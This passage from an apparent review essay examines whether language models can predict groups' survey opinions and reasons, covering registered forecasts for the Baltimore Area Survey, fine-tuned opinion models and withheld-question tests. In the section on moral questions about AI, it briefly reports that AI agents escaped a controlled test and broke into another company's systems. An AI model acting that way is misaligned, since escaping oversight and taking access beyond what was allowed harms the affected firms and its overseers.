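The left side is the information the rationale adds about the held-out answers for someone who already knows the label and the answer. It is zero because rewriting information can't add to it, a result known as the data processing inequality.

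A real language model has other knowledge, so a rationale can improve its predictions in two ways. It can pass on something the writer learned about the group in training and the predictor didn't, or help the predictor use what it already knew. If the same model writes the rationale and makes the predictions, only the second is possible. A rationale based on interviews with the group's members, by contrast, brings in new evidence.

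*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates that written reasoning may have little to do with a group's own reasons. The researchers trained three small open models on survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They varied the share of training examples that carried one group's answer from 0% to 100%. In one setting, the models also learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The answers came from Pew surveys, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning, so it was not a record of what any Democrat or Republican had said.

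Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the mix of opinions in their training examples, while models that answered directly exaggerated the more common opinion. After training on 70% Democratic answers, a model that reasoned first would take the Democratic side in roughly 70% of the answers that matched either party, and would write an argument each time. About three in ten of those arguments would favor the other party, so together they wouldn't reflect one party's outlook. Unless the model's answers cluster by topic, its argument on one question is little help in predicting which side it will take on the next.

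Here, reasoning brought the models' answers closer to the training frequencies. An opinion model could therefore write a sensible argument before every answer and match the percentages better as a result, without modeling the group's reasons.

### Reasoning before answering the same question

Most research uses an easier test than the full one, checking whether writing out reasons improves a model's answer to the question those reasons are about. In the largest comparison, *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026) collected 32 million simulated responses from ten open models to four surveys of political attitudes. They compared eight ways of getting answers from a model and found that producing reasoning first did not consistently bring the answers closer to people's. Methods that restrict what the model can output did best overall.

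This is good evidence against assuming that reasoning helps, but it doesn't show that the models' reasons were wrong. A model could give a group's reasons correctly and still predict no better, because it would have predicted the same answer without writing them down. The type of reasoning may also matter, since Li and Ji's prompt, which told models to work from values to beliefs to an answer, improved most predictions of treatment effects.

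Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had a model write claims about a survey question and predict a person's answer in separate steps. For each of the person's traits, such as sex, education or religion, the model wrote five claims and summarized them, noting any contradictions. It then read all the summaries and predicted the person's answer. Yu and colleagues tested this method on 100 people from the World Values Survey and compared it with direct answers and ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

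| Topic and model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Written claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Gender, Qwen 3 | 40% | 41% | 36% |
| Gender, Llama 4 | 33% | 42% | 40% |
| Politics, GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Politics, Qwen 3 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Politics, Llama 4 | 35% | 32% | 29% |

The figures are the share of exactly correct answers. Written claims were more accurate than the direct answer in only one of these six comparisons. However, they made the simulated answers more varied, and in five of nine combinations of model and topic (including religion), they gave the most accurate overall distribution. As in the Lithuanian audit, a method can match a group's percentages better without predicting individuals better.

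The claims explain part of the failure. On half of the questions, the model expressed the same view whichever trait it was writing about. For example, it agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay when writing about women and when writing about less educated people. If a model gives every group the same reasons, swapping one group's rationale for another's changes nothing, and the test will show no difference however good the predictor is. Researchers can check for this before running any predictions by having readers guess which group each rationale describes.

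When the claims did conflict, the predictor handled them badly. One man with a middle level of education agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The claims about men suggested that he would agree, but the claims about education suggested that he would disagree. The model predicted that he would disagree and gave his belief in equal access as the reason.

### Reasons that don't drive the prediction

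A rationale can also name considerations that had no influence on the model's own prediction. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, looked for what influenced models' predictions without asking the models for reasons. They had models answer 30 policy questions as if they were respondents to a 2021 American survey, and fitted the same regression to the human and simulated answers to see how strongly each trait predicted them. The draft's abstract gives the number of models as 18, but its results table lists 30.

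The simulated answers depended heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that the models used other traits correctly. Suppose a model's rationale attributes a Republican woman's view on abortion to her faith, but the model would have predicted the same view for a Republican who never goes to church. Her faith then played no part in the prediction. Comparing the rationale with regression weights like these would reveal the mismatch.

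The most accurate model in the study, a version of Anthropic's Claude, predicted 72.1% of individual answers correctly. Its reported reduction in error implies that always giving the majority answer would have been right about 57% of the time. A model can make most of that gain from information about what each party thinks, without any about why.

Shor and colleagues also tried changing only the order in which the prompt listed a person's traits. Over 100 random orders, support on one abortion question varied from 21% to 41% among the same 200 people simulated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The people's circumstances hadn't changed, so their reasons couldn't explain the difference. A rationale test should therefore average over several orders of the same information. Otherwise, the effect of the order could easily outweigh an effect of half a point.

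### Training a model to reason toward one person's answers

The main strength of *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) is its predictions on questions held out of training. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model learned from that person's or party's known answers, then reasoned about and answered the held-out questions.

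In the first of two training stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated examples in which an argument led to the real answer. For the Swiss candidates and the Americans, another language model had written arguments for both sides of every question, so these were not the person's own reasons. The German data include the parties' explanations of their positions.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at a question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. An attempt earned one point for the right answer and up to one more for the right format, and lost a little for being too long or too short. The score did not depend on whether the person would give the same reasons.

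Berdoz and colleagues report the macro-F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies each answer option, averaged over the options. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores badly, even if that answer is common. These are the results for Magistral 24B, the best of their three models.

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
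| Most common answer in training | 37.4 | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| Known answers in the prompt, no training | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Fine-tuning on arguments | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

The full method did best on all three datasets. In the German data, the fully trained model answered 75% of the held-out questions correctly, while the answer shares imply that always giving a party's most common answer would have been right on about 61%.

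It is less clear that reasoning produced this gain. All three trained methods in the table write an argument before answering, so the differences between them come from how they were trained. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require a model trained with the same reward for right answers but without writing an argument first. Such a model might learn just as well that a candidate is, for example, a conservative who favors nuclear power.

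The samples are also small. The Swiss test has 216 answers, so an accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and fine-tuning alone reached 71%. Comparing methods on the same questions removes some of the noise, but the paper's significance tests cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same models. They don't show that the advantage would hold for other candidates or questions.

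Some of the generated reasoning is clearly not the person's. A model trained on a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, an argument that Berdoz and colleagues consider unlikely in this debate. Another began by defending same-sex marriage and drifted into the regulation of street prostitution. Berdoz and colleagues also observed models that argued in line with a person's views on one topic but not on others. A rationale test should pick up this last failure in particular, since each argument can look fine when read separately.

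One of their experiments comes close to swapping rationales. In the fine-tuning data for the Swiss candidates, they replaced the arguments with ones written from a progressive or a conservative point of view, but kept the answers. Progressive arguments made predictions for right-wing candidates much worse. Conservative arguments also made predictions for left-wing candidates worse, though by less. Arguments from a candidate's own side did not consistently improve predictions.

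The arguments therefore mattered mostly by doing harm when they were wrong for the person. The same could happen in a rationale test. If the error is 0.15 with the answer alone, 0.15 with the group's own rationale and 0.17 with a swapped one, the 0.02 difference between the rationales might look like a success, although the group's own rationale added nothing. Researchers need the answer-only condition to notice this.

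### Profiles written from many answers

A single answer provides very little information for writing a rationale. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) started from a set of a person's earlier ratings. One model condensed these ratings into a short description of the person's values, and a second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

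The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings and predicted better than demographic traits. When the researchers changed a description, the predictions shifted in a direction that fit its new meaning. Grouping people by their descriptions also explained more of their disagreements than the most predictive demographic grouping did. This is the best evidence that a text written by one model can help another predict a person's opinions on new questions.

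The original ratings predicted better than the descriptions, as we should expect if the writer worked only from those ratings. The advantage of a value profile is that people can read it, correct it and see why a prediction changed. But a description such as "puts personal freedom before safety" could be either a reason that the person acts on or a good summary of a pattern in their answers.

Researchers could also find two people who gave nearly the same earlier answers but different reasons in an interview, and swap the descriptions based on those interviews. If the predictions for both people got worse, the descriptions would contain information that the earlier answers did not.

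### Scoring the reasons themselves

Researchers could compare a model's reasons directly with people's instead of using the reasons to predict answers. Li and colleagues, who turned one interview into a graph of causes and effects in their surveillance example, propose a benchmark called RECAP for this purpose. It would use interviews in which people explain their views and say what would change their minds. A model would have to reconstruct a person's graph, explain their position or predict their response to a changed assumption.

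The proposal has three measures. Motif alignment compares the structure of the model's graph with the person's, where a motif is a short chain such as surveillance → crime rate → public safety. Belief coherence measures whether the model's reasoning is internally consistent. Counterfactual robustness measures whether its conclusions change sensibly when the researchers intervene on a cause.

Motifs are also meant to carry over between topics. If a person has explained their views on dense housing and public transport, a model should be able to combine the two explanations to predict their view of building homes near stations. This is in effect the rationale test, except that the reasons are represented as a graph instead of a paragraph.

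Li and colleagues presented RECAP as a framework and reported no benchmark results. They said the tools for building such graphs and the datasets on housing, surveillance and healthcare were still in development. It is therefore unknown whether current models would score well, or whether high scores would correlate with better predictions.

There is reason to doubt that a generated rationale predicts a group's other answers, because people often justify their opinions after the fact. A model could therefore reproduce someone's explanation perfectly without capturing what would change their mind, as the polls on the death penalty suggest. Li and colleagues reply that human justifications, even imperfect ones, still draw on memories, values and beliefs about causes. That may be true, but it doesn't show how well a particular justification predicts the person's other answers. A benchmark could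 test this by scoring every graph twice, once against the interview and once against the person's answers to questions the interview didn't cover.

### How loosely people's opinions hang together

Even a perfect rationale can't predict other answers well if people's opinions on different issues are only loosely related, and they often are. The classic evidence is Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which compared candidates for the US Congress with a sample of the general public. Opinions on different domestic issues had an average correlation of about .53 among the candidates and about .23 among the public.

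If two yes-or-no questions both split people evenly and their answers have a correlation of *r*, a person's answer to one predicts their answer to the other correctly with probability (1 + *r*)/2. Converse used a rank correlation, so the formula applies only roughly, but it gives about 77% for the candidates and 62% for the public, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be one reason to expect models of politicians, such as the Swiss candidates, to do better than models of ordinary voters.

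Converse also found that when interviewers asked people the same question two years later, only about 13 in 20 took the same side as before, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He concluded that many had no real opinion on such issues. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue that much of the inconsistency comes from measuring opinions badly, because averages over many questions on a topic are far more stable. If they are right, researchers can raise the limit on how well a rationale predicts answers by scoring it against several questions on each topic instead of one.

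Group averages remove much of this randomness, since one person's inconsistency tends to cancel another's. But the loose connection between opinions still limits what a group's reasons can predict. In the example of Alder and Birch, everyone who worried about exploitation would ban high-interest loans, and nobody else would. More realistically, 60% of the worried and 40% of everyone else might favor a ban. In Alder, the correlation between worrying about exploitation and favoring a ban would then be .20, close to Converse's figure for the public.

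| Who would ban the loans | Alder | Birch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who worry about exploitation, and nobody else | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 60% of those who worry, and 40% of the others | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

Each town has the same reasons in both rows, but in the second row, a perfect predictor would lose only 8 points by reading the wrong rationale. So if a predictor scores only slightly worse with a swapped rationale than with the group's own, that may be the largest difference possible with the human data.

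Researchers can estimate this limit by asking people directly about their reasons, such as whether they think payment exploits the poor. They would then use a regression to predict each group's other answers with and without the responses to that question. Suppose a written rationale reduces the average error by 0.005. If people's actual answers about exploitation reduce it by 0.006, the rationale provides most of the possible improvement, but if they reduce it by 0.05, it provides only a tenth. Researchers have to fit and score the regression on different respondents, or they will overestimate the limit.

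A predictor that overestimates how consistent people are can do worse with a correct rationale than without one. Given the rationale that few people in Birch worry about exploitation, it might predict that only 10% would ban the loans. The actual figure is 42%, so it would be off by 32 points, while a guess of 50% made without the rationale would be off by 8. This is a risk with current models, since Bang and colleagues found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were too strongly correlated.

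In that case, the writer has described Birch correctly, but the predictor has misused the description. To check whether the writer or the predictor is at fault, researchers can have human readers record which considerations each rationale mentions and how common it says they are. A regression fitted on other groups' survey answers can then make the same predictions from those records. If the regression predicts well where the language model predicted badly, the rationales gave the right reasons, and the model misjudged how much those reasons affect the group's other answers.

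## Predictions registered before a survey is fielded: Baltimore, 2026

A model that has already seen the results can pass every test described so far more easily. The surest protection is to record the model's predictions before anyone answers the questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* with the Baltimore Area Survey, which is conducted every year with a new sample of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County.

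The aim was to find out whether simulated respondents could help researchers choose survey questions. For that purpose, ranking the questions correctly matters more than predicting exact percentages. For example, a question that nearly everyone answers the same way wastes space in the questionnaire.

### From the 2025 survey to the 2026 predictions

Bafna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey. Each prompt contained the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, followed by the 2026 questions. On July 8, 2026, when the questionnaire was final but nobody had answered it, the researchers registered their predictions and the tests they would apply. Afterwards, 1,161 residents took the survey.

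The main test covered 22 questions. Most were about everyday life, such as how often people walk, how long they keep their windows open and whether local businesses meet their family's needs. Two were more sensitive, on fear of deportation and trust in Johns Hopkins University, where the researchers work.

For each question, they registered three kinds of prediction:

- the mean answer, on a scale from 0 (the first option) to 1 (the last);
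- the variance, which measures how widely the answers spread and is zero if everyone agrees;
- the difference between two groups, such as city and county residents, in standard deviations, with a plus or minus sign for its direction.

On satisfaction with local businesses, GPT-4.1 predicted a mean of 0.55, which was exactly right. It predicted that city residents would score 0.65 standard deviations lower than county residents, and they scored 0.48 lower. It also predicted a variance of 0.03, less than half the actual 0.07.

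### What registration rules out

GPT-4.1 couldn't have memorized the 2026 answers because they didn't exist yet. Registration also prevented the researchers from trying many prompts and keeping the one that matched the results best. They had chosen the model and the prompt by testing them on the 2024 survey.

The model could still have learned older results, because only nine of the 22 questions were wholly new. Three had appeared before with different answer options, and ten had been in the 2024 survey. When Bafna and colleagues left out those ten, the predictions of mean answers improved slightly, so there is no sign that old results inflated the score.

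The prompts could also contain the answer to a question. The 2025 survey also included the question of whether people had opened a window in the past 24 hours, and every simulated respondent repeated the answer in its prompt. The prediction was therefore 64%, but only 37.5% of residents said in 2026 that they had opened a window.

Registered predictions can still contain coding errors. Here, an error removed valid simulated answers to four questions. Bafna and colleagues later corrected it using the stored answers and no 2026 data, but only the uncorrected figures were registered before the survey.

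### How well the predictions ranked the questions

The researchers ranked the questions by each predicted quantity and by the real one, then compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of questions, and *d* is the difference between a question's positions in the two orders. The formula is exact when there are no ties. With 22 questions, a ρ of .71 means a question is typically about five places off, compared with nine for a random order.

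| Questions ranked by | GPT-4.1, corrected | GPT-4.1, as registered | Most similar 2025 question | Average of 2025 questions on the topic | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | .71 | .62 | .22 | .19 | .98 |
| Variance | .31 | .29 | .43 | .02 | .92 |
| City vs. county | .88 | .88 | .21 | −.05 | .88 |
| Black vs. White | .68 | .68 | .40 | −.03 | .87 |
| Conservative vs. liberal | .08 | .36 | .35 | −.07 | .35 |
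| Full-time employed vs. unemployed | .57 | .43 | .35 | .20 | .55 |

GPT-4.1 clearly beat both baselines at predicting the means, but the baselines were weak. The first chose the most similar question by shared words, which matched a question about walking with one about attending religious services. For the ten questions from 2024, copying the 2024 results would have been a much harder baseline to beat. Across 44 questions that appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the rank order of the means in the two years correlated at .98.

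Another simple baseline is to always predict the middle of the scale. By the published figures, its average error would have been 0.18, compared with 0.11 for GPT-4.1. On the seven questions about neighborhoods and moving, however, this baseline would have had a slightly lower error than the model (0.15 against 0.17).

The .31 was not statistically significant, and the word-matching baseline did better. The simulated respondents agreed with each other too much. All of them said they never cycled, and 85% said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. Pew Research Center also found too much agreement in its simulated survey, where 98% said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real respondents.

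**Group differences.** The model's best result was for city and county residents, and its worst was for conservatives and liberals. To judge these results, we need to know how much of the human ranking is noise.

### Why .35 is not the highest possible score

Bafna and colleagues estimated the noise by randomly splitting the 2026 respondents into halves and correlating the two halves' rankings. For conservatives and liberals, the typical correlation was only .35. The two groups differed by just 0.15 standard deviations on the average question, and the sample included only 211 conservatives.

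A model could score higher than .35, though, because a prediction adds no sampling noise of its own and the full sample is less noisy than half of it. If two halves correlate at *r*, a perfect prediction should correlate with the full sample at roughly

√(2*r* / (1 + *r*))

For *r* = .35, this gives a limit of .72. The model's .08 is therefore poor, but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −.40 to .56. The limit is about .97 for both city against county and Black against White residents, so the model's .88 on the first comparison was good and its .68 on the second left considerable room for improvement.

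### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1, one on the answers of 85 people from the 2024 survey and one on those of 85 people from the 2025 survey. These versions scored .64 and .69 at ranking the means, no better than the original model. They ranked the variances better than it did, at .43 and .44, and came closer to the real amount of disagreement.

The version trained on 2024 data reached .54 on conservatives and liberals, compared with .11 for the other version. Removing any one of six questions makes the .54 statistically nonsignificant. The 2024 survey also included ten of the test's questions, which may have raised that version's score.

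### Everyday knowledge or reasons

Registering predictions before the survey is fielded rules out recalled results as an explanation for their accuracy. Most other rival explanations remain, because many of these predictions require only general knowledge. For example, someone who has never seen the survey could guess that few people in Baltimore cycle daily, and that city residents own fewer cars and see more vacant lots than county residents do.

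The model also had each person's earlier answers. A resident who complained about vacant buildings in 2025 would probably complain about vacant lots too. A copula could make the same prediction from any survey that asked both questions.

The group differences support this reading. If we keep only the direction of each predicted difference in the published figures, the correlation is about .74 for city against county and .78 for Black against White residents. For race, the predicted sizes made the ranking worse. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference alone, the correlation fell to .48 for city against county and −.05 for race.

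Knowing roughly which group is better off is enough to predict the direction of most differences between the groups. A model that represented the groups' reasons should also predict fairly well which questions divide them most.

The model predicted attitudes less accurately than behavior. The rank correlation between its predicted means and the residents' actual means was .85 for nine questions about behavior and experiences, but only .63 for 13 questions about attitudes and perceptions. It predicted an average fear of deportation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the residents' average was 0.16. This may be because its training data end in June 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

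The model also overestimated how much residents knew. In an additional question about local neighborhoods, it predicted that 4% of people would know nothing about one called Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing about it. This is a problem for modeling people's reasons, because a consideration can't influence people who have never heard of it.

The Baltimore study is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can predict some results it has never seen. It adds little evidence that the model represents reasons, because a model that only matched answer frequencies could also have passed if it had general knowledge and 258 answers per person.

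### A registered test with moral questions

Replacing the questions with moral ones would make everyday knowledge less useful, but a model could still score well by placing conservatives to the right of liberals on every question, because the two groups differ more on abortion than on windows. The registered prediction should be about a change in opinion that a group's general leaning doesn't imply.

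A premise change would provide this. For kidney payments, the researchers would register how far the model expects each group's opposition to fall when the scheme bars poor sellers. They would also register:

- the same predictions made without people's earlier answers, to show how much those answers contribute;
- the predictions of simple baselines, such as the nearest earlier question;
- forecasts by people who know the region, to show which results common sense can predict.

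The most informative results would be those that the model predicted correctly and the baselines and forecasters did not. Registration would make such a success hard to dismiss, because the researchers could not have picked the favorable cases afterwards.

The Baltimore sample would be too small for this test. If its 211 conservatives and 412 liberals were split between the ordinary and the changed question, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' shifts would be about 17 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 11 times as many people.

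### Questions dated after a model's training cutoff

An easier safeguard is to test a model on surveys conducted after its stated training cutoff. Models can score much higher when they have memorized the answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting, models' accuracy was 0.05 to 0.26 higher on questions settled before their cutoff than on later ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions.

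A model's training data may still include events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in the middle of that month. They note that the answer might have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit.

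A cutoff may also apply only to the first stage of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its pre-training data end in September 2025, but its later training data run to May 2026.

Paleka and colleagues recommend the model's release date as a stricter limit. A model that can't search the web and isn't changed after release has no access to later results. But the researchers can see those results and may adjust their prompts until the predictions match. They could do the same with unpublished results, such as those of some experiments that GPT-4 predicted, unless someone else holds the data.

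A cutoff can apply to the survey data or to a model's training, so it is also important to check which one a study uses. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 and had them predict the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. Bafna and colleagues cite this as a test on answers given after a model's training cutoff, but 2023 is only where the researchers divided the survey data. GPT-5.4 and the other models in the study are much newer, so they could have learned the later results.

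On one set of questions in that study, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of people's answers when it had no information about them and 53% when it had their most relevant earlier answers.

Using later questions or registering predictions does not give a model recent news. Pew Research Center's simulation missed the fall in Trump's approval and put the share of adults who had heard a lot about data centers at 3%, when it was actually 25%.

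### Questions withheld from fine-tuning

Researchers can also leave some questions out when training an opinion model, then test it on those questions. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) did this with the General Social Survey, using 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, encoded the text of each question. A second network learned from the survey how each respondent tended to answer and how answers varied by year.

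They compared three kinds of gap in the data.

| What was missing from training | AUC | Correlation of predicted and real percentages | Predictions within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | .868 | above .98 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers in a particular year | .862 | above .98 | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers in every year | .701 | .68 | 17.5% |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who agreed than to one who disagreed, so .5 is chance. The model did well when it had other answers to the same question, but much worse when it had none.

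Matching answer frequencies can explain most of the model's success on missing years. When a question was asked in several other years, a trend line through those results predicts the missing percentage about as well as the model does. A trend line can't predict answers to a question that was never asked, so the third row is more relevant to reason-modeling.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. In a later comparison on 2018 data, Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o each person's answers to the ten questions most closely related to the one being predicted. GPT-4o correctly predicted 70.3% of answers to never-asked questions, compared with 67.2% for Kim and Lee's own model, but scored slightly lower on a second measure of accuracy.

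Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a similar contrast for a system called THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents.

Withholding a question from fine-tuning is the weakest of these safeguards because the question's results may have been in the language model's original training data. It also leaves similar questions in the fine-tuning data. Kim and Lee found that removing the 50 most correlated questions hardly reduced accuracy on missing years, but they did not report this check for never-asked questions. They caution that their withheld questions all relate to subjects the survey has covered, so the .68 may not hold for new subjects.

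## Moral questions about AI that no survey has asked

A harder test than Kim and Lee's withheld questions would use subjects on which pollsters have little data. AI is a good source of these because it keeps creating situations people have never had to judge. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew about the break-in at first. Few people can have had a settled view of who is to blame for such an event.

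By early October, the question was no longer new. YouGov had asked people in Britain a very similar one, and in every age group, 55% to 58% mainly blamed the AI company. In August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, already listed 1,785 questions about AI from 50 countries. Researchers who want to ask a new question therefore have to search the existing ones first.

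### What pollsters have already asked

Pollsters repeat the best-known questions every year. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The total variation distance from the June 2025 results is 2 points, so copying those results would have predicted the 2026 answers almost exactly.

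Pollsters have also often asked about regulation. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a February Pew survey in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes an October poll of registered voters in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

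In its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), the Sentience Institute, a research organization, asks about less familiar matters, including sentient AI, which could have experiences of its own. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that 66% of Americans in late 2024 supported a ban on developing sentient AI. 17% said such AI already exists, 45% said it does not, and 38% were not sure. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI in the 2023 survey.

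The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public input on AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, who also explained their answers. Agnew, the organization's research director, reports that 36.3% had at some point felt that an AI was conscious or truly understood them. The organization's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that most people hold the builders of AI agents primarily accountable, rather than users or regulators.

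### New wordings, new questions and new topics

A question can be new in different ways, and each leaves a frequency-matcher different material to work with.

| What is new | Example | Older answers that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | Should the rules for AI companies be tougher? | The group's answers on stricter AI regulation |
| The question, on a familiar topic | Who is to blame for a break-in if the AI company took every required precaution? | The group's answers about blame for other AI accidents |
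| The topic | Is it wrong to shut down an AI system that asks to stay on? | The group's answers about animals, or about rights in general |

New wording can still change the result. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. The party gap is 5 points in that survey and 19 in the Reuters poll. Different dates and samples may explain some of this, but anyone predicting the gap for a third wording would have to choose between two quite different results as a guide.

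A topic that no survey has covered may still be familiar from other sources. Novels and films have for decades depicted machines that resist being switched off, and people have argued about such machines online. A language model could have learned the usual opinions from those arguments without any survey data.

### Borrowing from older issues

Suppose people who want more protection for animals also want more protection for AI systems. A model could then accurately predict a group's opinions on AI from its opinions on animals, without representing why the group cares about either.

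The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test in which a model receives a group's profile and some of its earlier answers, then predicts the group's answer distribution for a new question. In its example, 70% of young urban women in the United States find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must predict the group's answers about bonds with AI chatbots. If the true figure for "completely acceptable" were near 70%, a program that copied the answer about pets would appear to understand the group.

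Party lines are another source. Democrats usually favor more regulation of business than Republicans do, so a model with no information about AI could predict which party would want stricter AI rules. That prediction would have been correct in both polls above.

On other questions about AI, older survey results by party are misleading. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Estimates copied from the earlier results would have been off by 12 points for Democrats and 11 for Republicans, and would have shown the wrong party as more confident. The error would not have shown up in the national figure, which hardly moved from 46%.

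One possible explanation is that people's confidence depends on who they think controls the technology, and Donald Trump has repeatedly supported AI as president. Researchers could tell a model trained before 2025 about his support and check whether its predictions for the two parties switch places. The result would be weaker evidence than a registered prediction.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that opinions on AI don't closely follow age or party, and that people who expect AI to cost jobs are also more pessimistic on other questions about it. A simple program that used only people's answers about jobs might therefore predict their other answers better than one that used only their party.

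### The nearest earlier question for the same group

Applying the nearest-earlier-question baseline to each group separately would show how well a group's answers to the most similar earlier question predict its answers to a new one. The most similar question is harder to choose for questions about AI than for questions about walking or cycling.

For example, the nearest question to whether it is wrong to shut down a system that objects might be the one on banning sentient AI. But the two questions have different answer options, so researchers have to decide which ones correspond. People who want the ban because such a system could suffer may think it wrong to shut one down. Others may want the ban because sentient AI would be dangerous, and they would presumably favor a shutdown. Copying the 66% support for the ban would therefore predict that either 66% or 34% oppose the shutdown, depending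 on which reason the researchers assume. The safest course is to register several versions of the baseline and report how the model does against each.

The same difficulty arises with blame. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), 12% of Americans ranked the hosting platform as most responsible for harmful AI-made political content. When an AI agent breaks into a firm's systems, it's unclear whether the platform corresponds to the AI company or to the firm.

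Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, automated a baseline of this kind for individuals. They used one survey on automated driving, with 500 people and 22 questions, and one on light electric vehicles, with 426 people and 21 questions. They hid some of each person's answers and had three recent language models fill them in. The baseline turned each possible answer into a sentence and used a standard text-comparison model to choose the one closest in meaning to something the person had already said.

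All three language models beat the baseline on automated driving. On light electric vehicles, they did no better than the baseline when given only 20% of a person's answers, or about four. The better of two baseline versions reproduced the relationships between the questions slightly more closely than the language models did, scoring 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 to 0.91.

The data on automated driving are public, unlike the data on light electric vehicles, so memorized answers may explain part of the models' success. Automated driving is also more widely studied, which could explain it too. Either way, a language model's advantage over borrowed answers was smallest where it had the least related information, and it would also have little related information about a new moral question.

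### Attempts to predict opinions on AI

No one appears to have published a model's predictions of moral opinions about AI before the survey that would test them. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl predicted answers that people had already given, and their questions were about vehicles, not morality. The Collective Intelligence Project is piloting its framework on earlier Global Dialogues, and its description gives no scores. Since the Dialogues took place every other month in 2025, the organization could easily register a model's predictions before the next round. The participants' explanations would help it choose questions that groups answer for different reasons.

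*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) offers some guidance on how to obtain such predictions. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to predict how 20 groups, such as very conservative white women, answered 84 policy questions from a large 2022 American survey. Asking the model for a group's whole answer distribution matched the survey better than simulating 20 individuals in 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The simulated individuals often all gave the same answer, which would be especially misleading on a new moral question that divides people.

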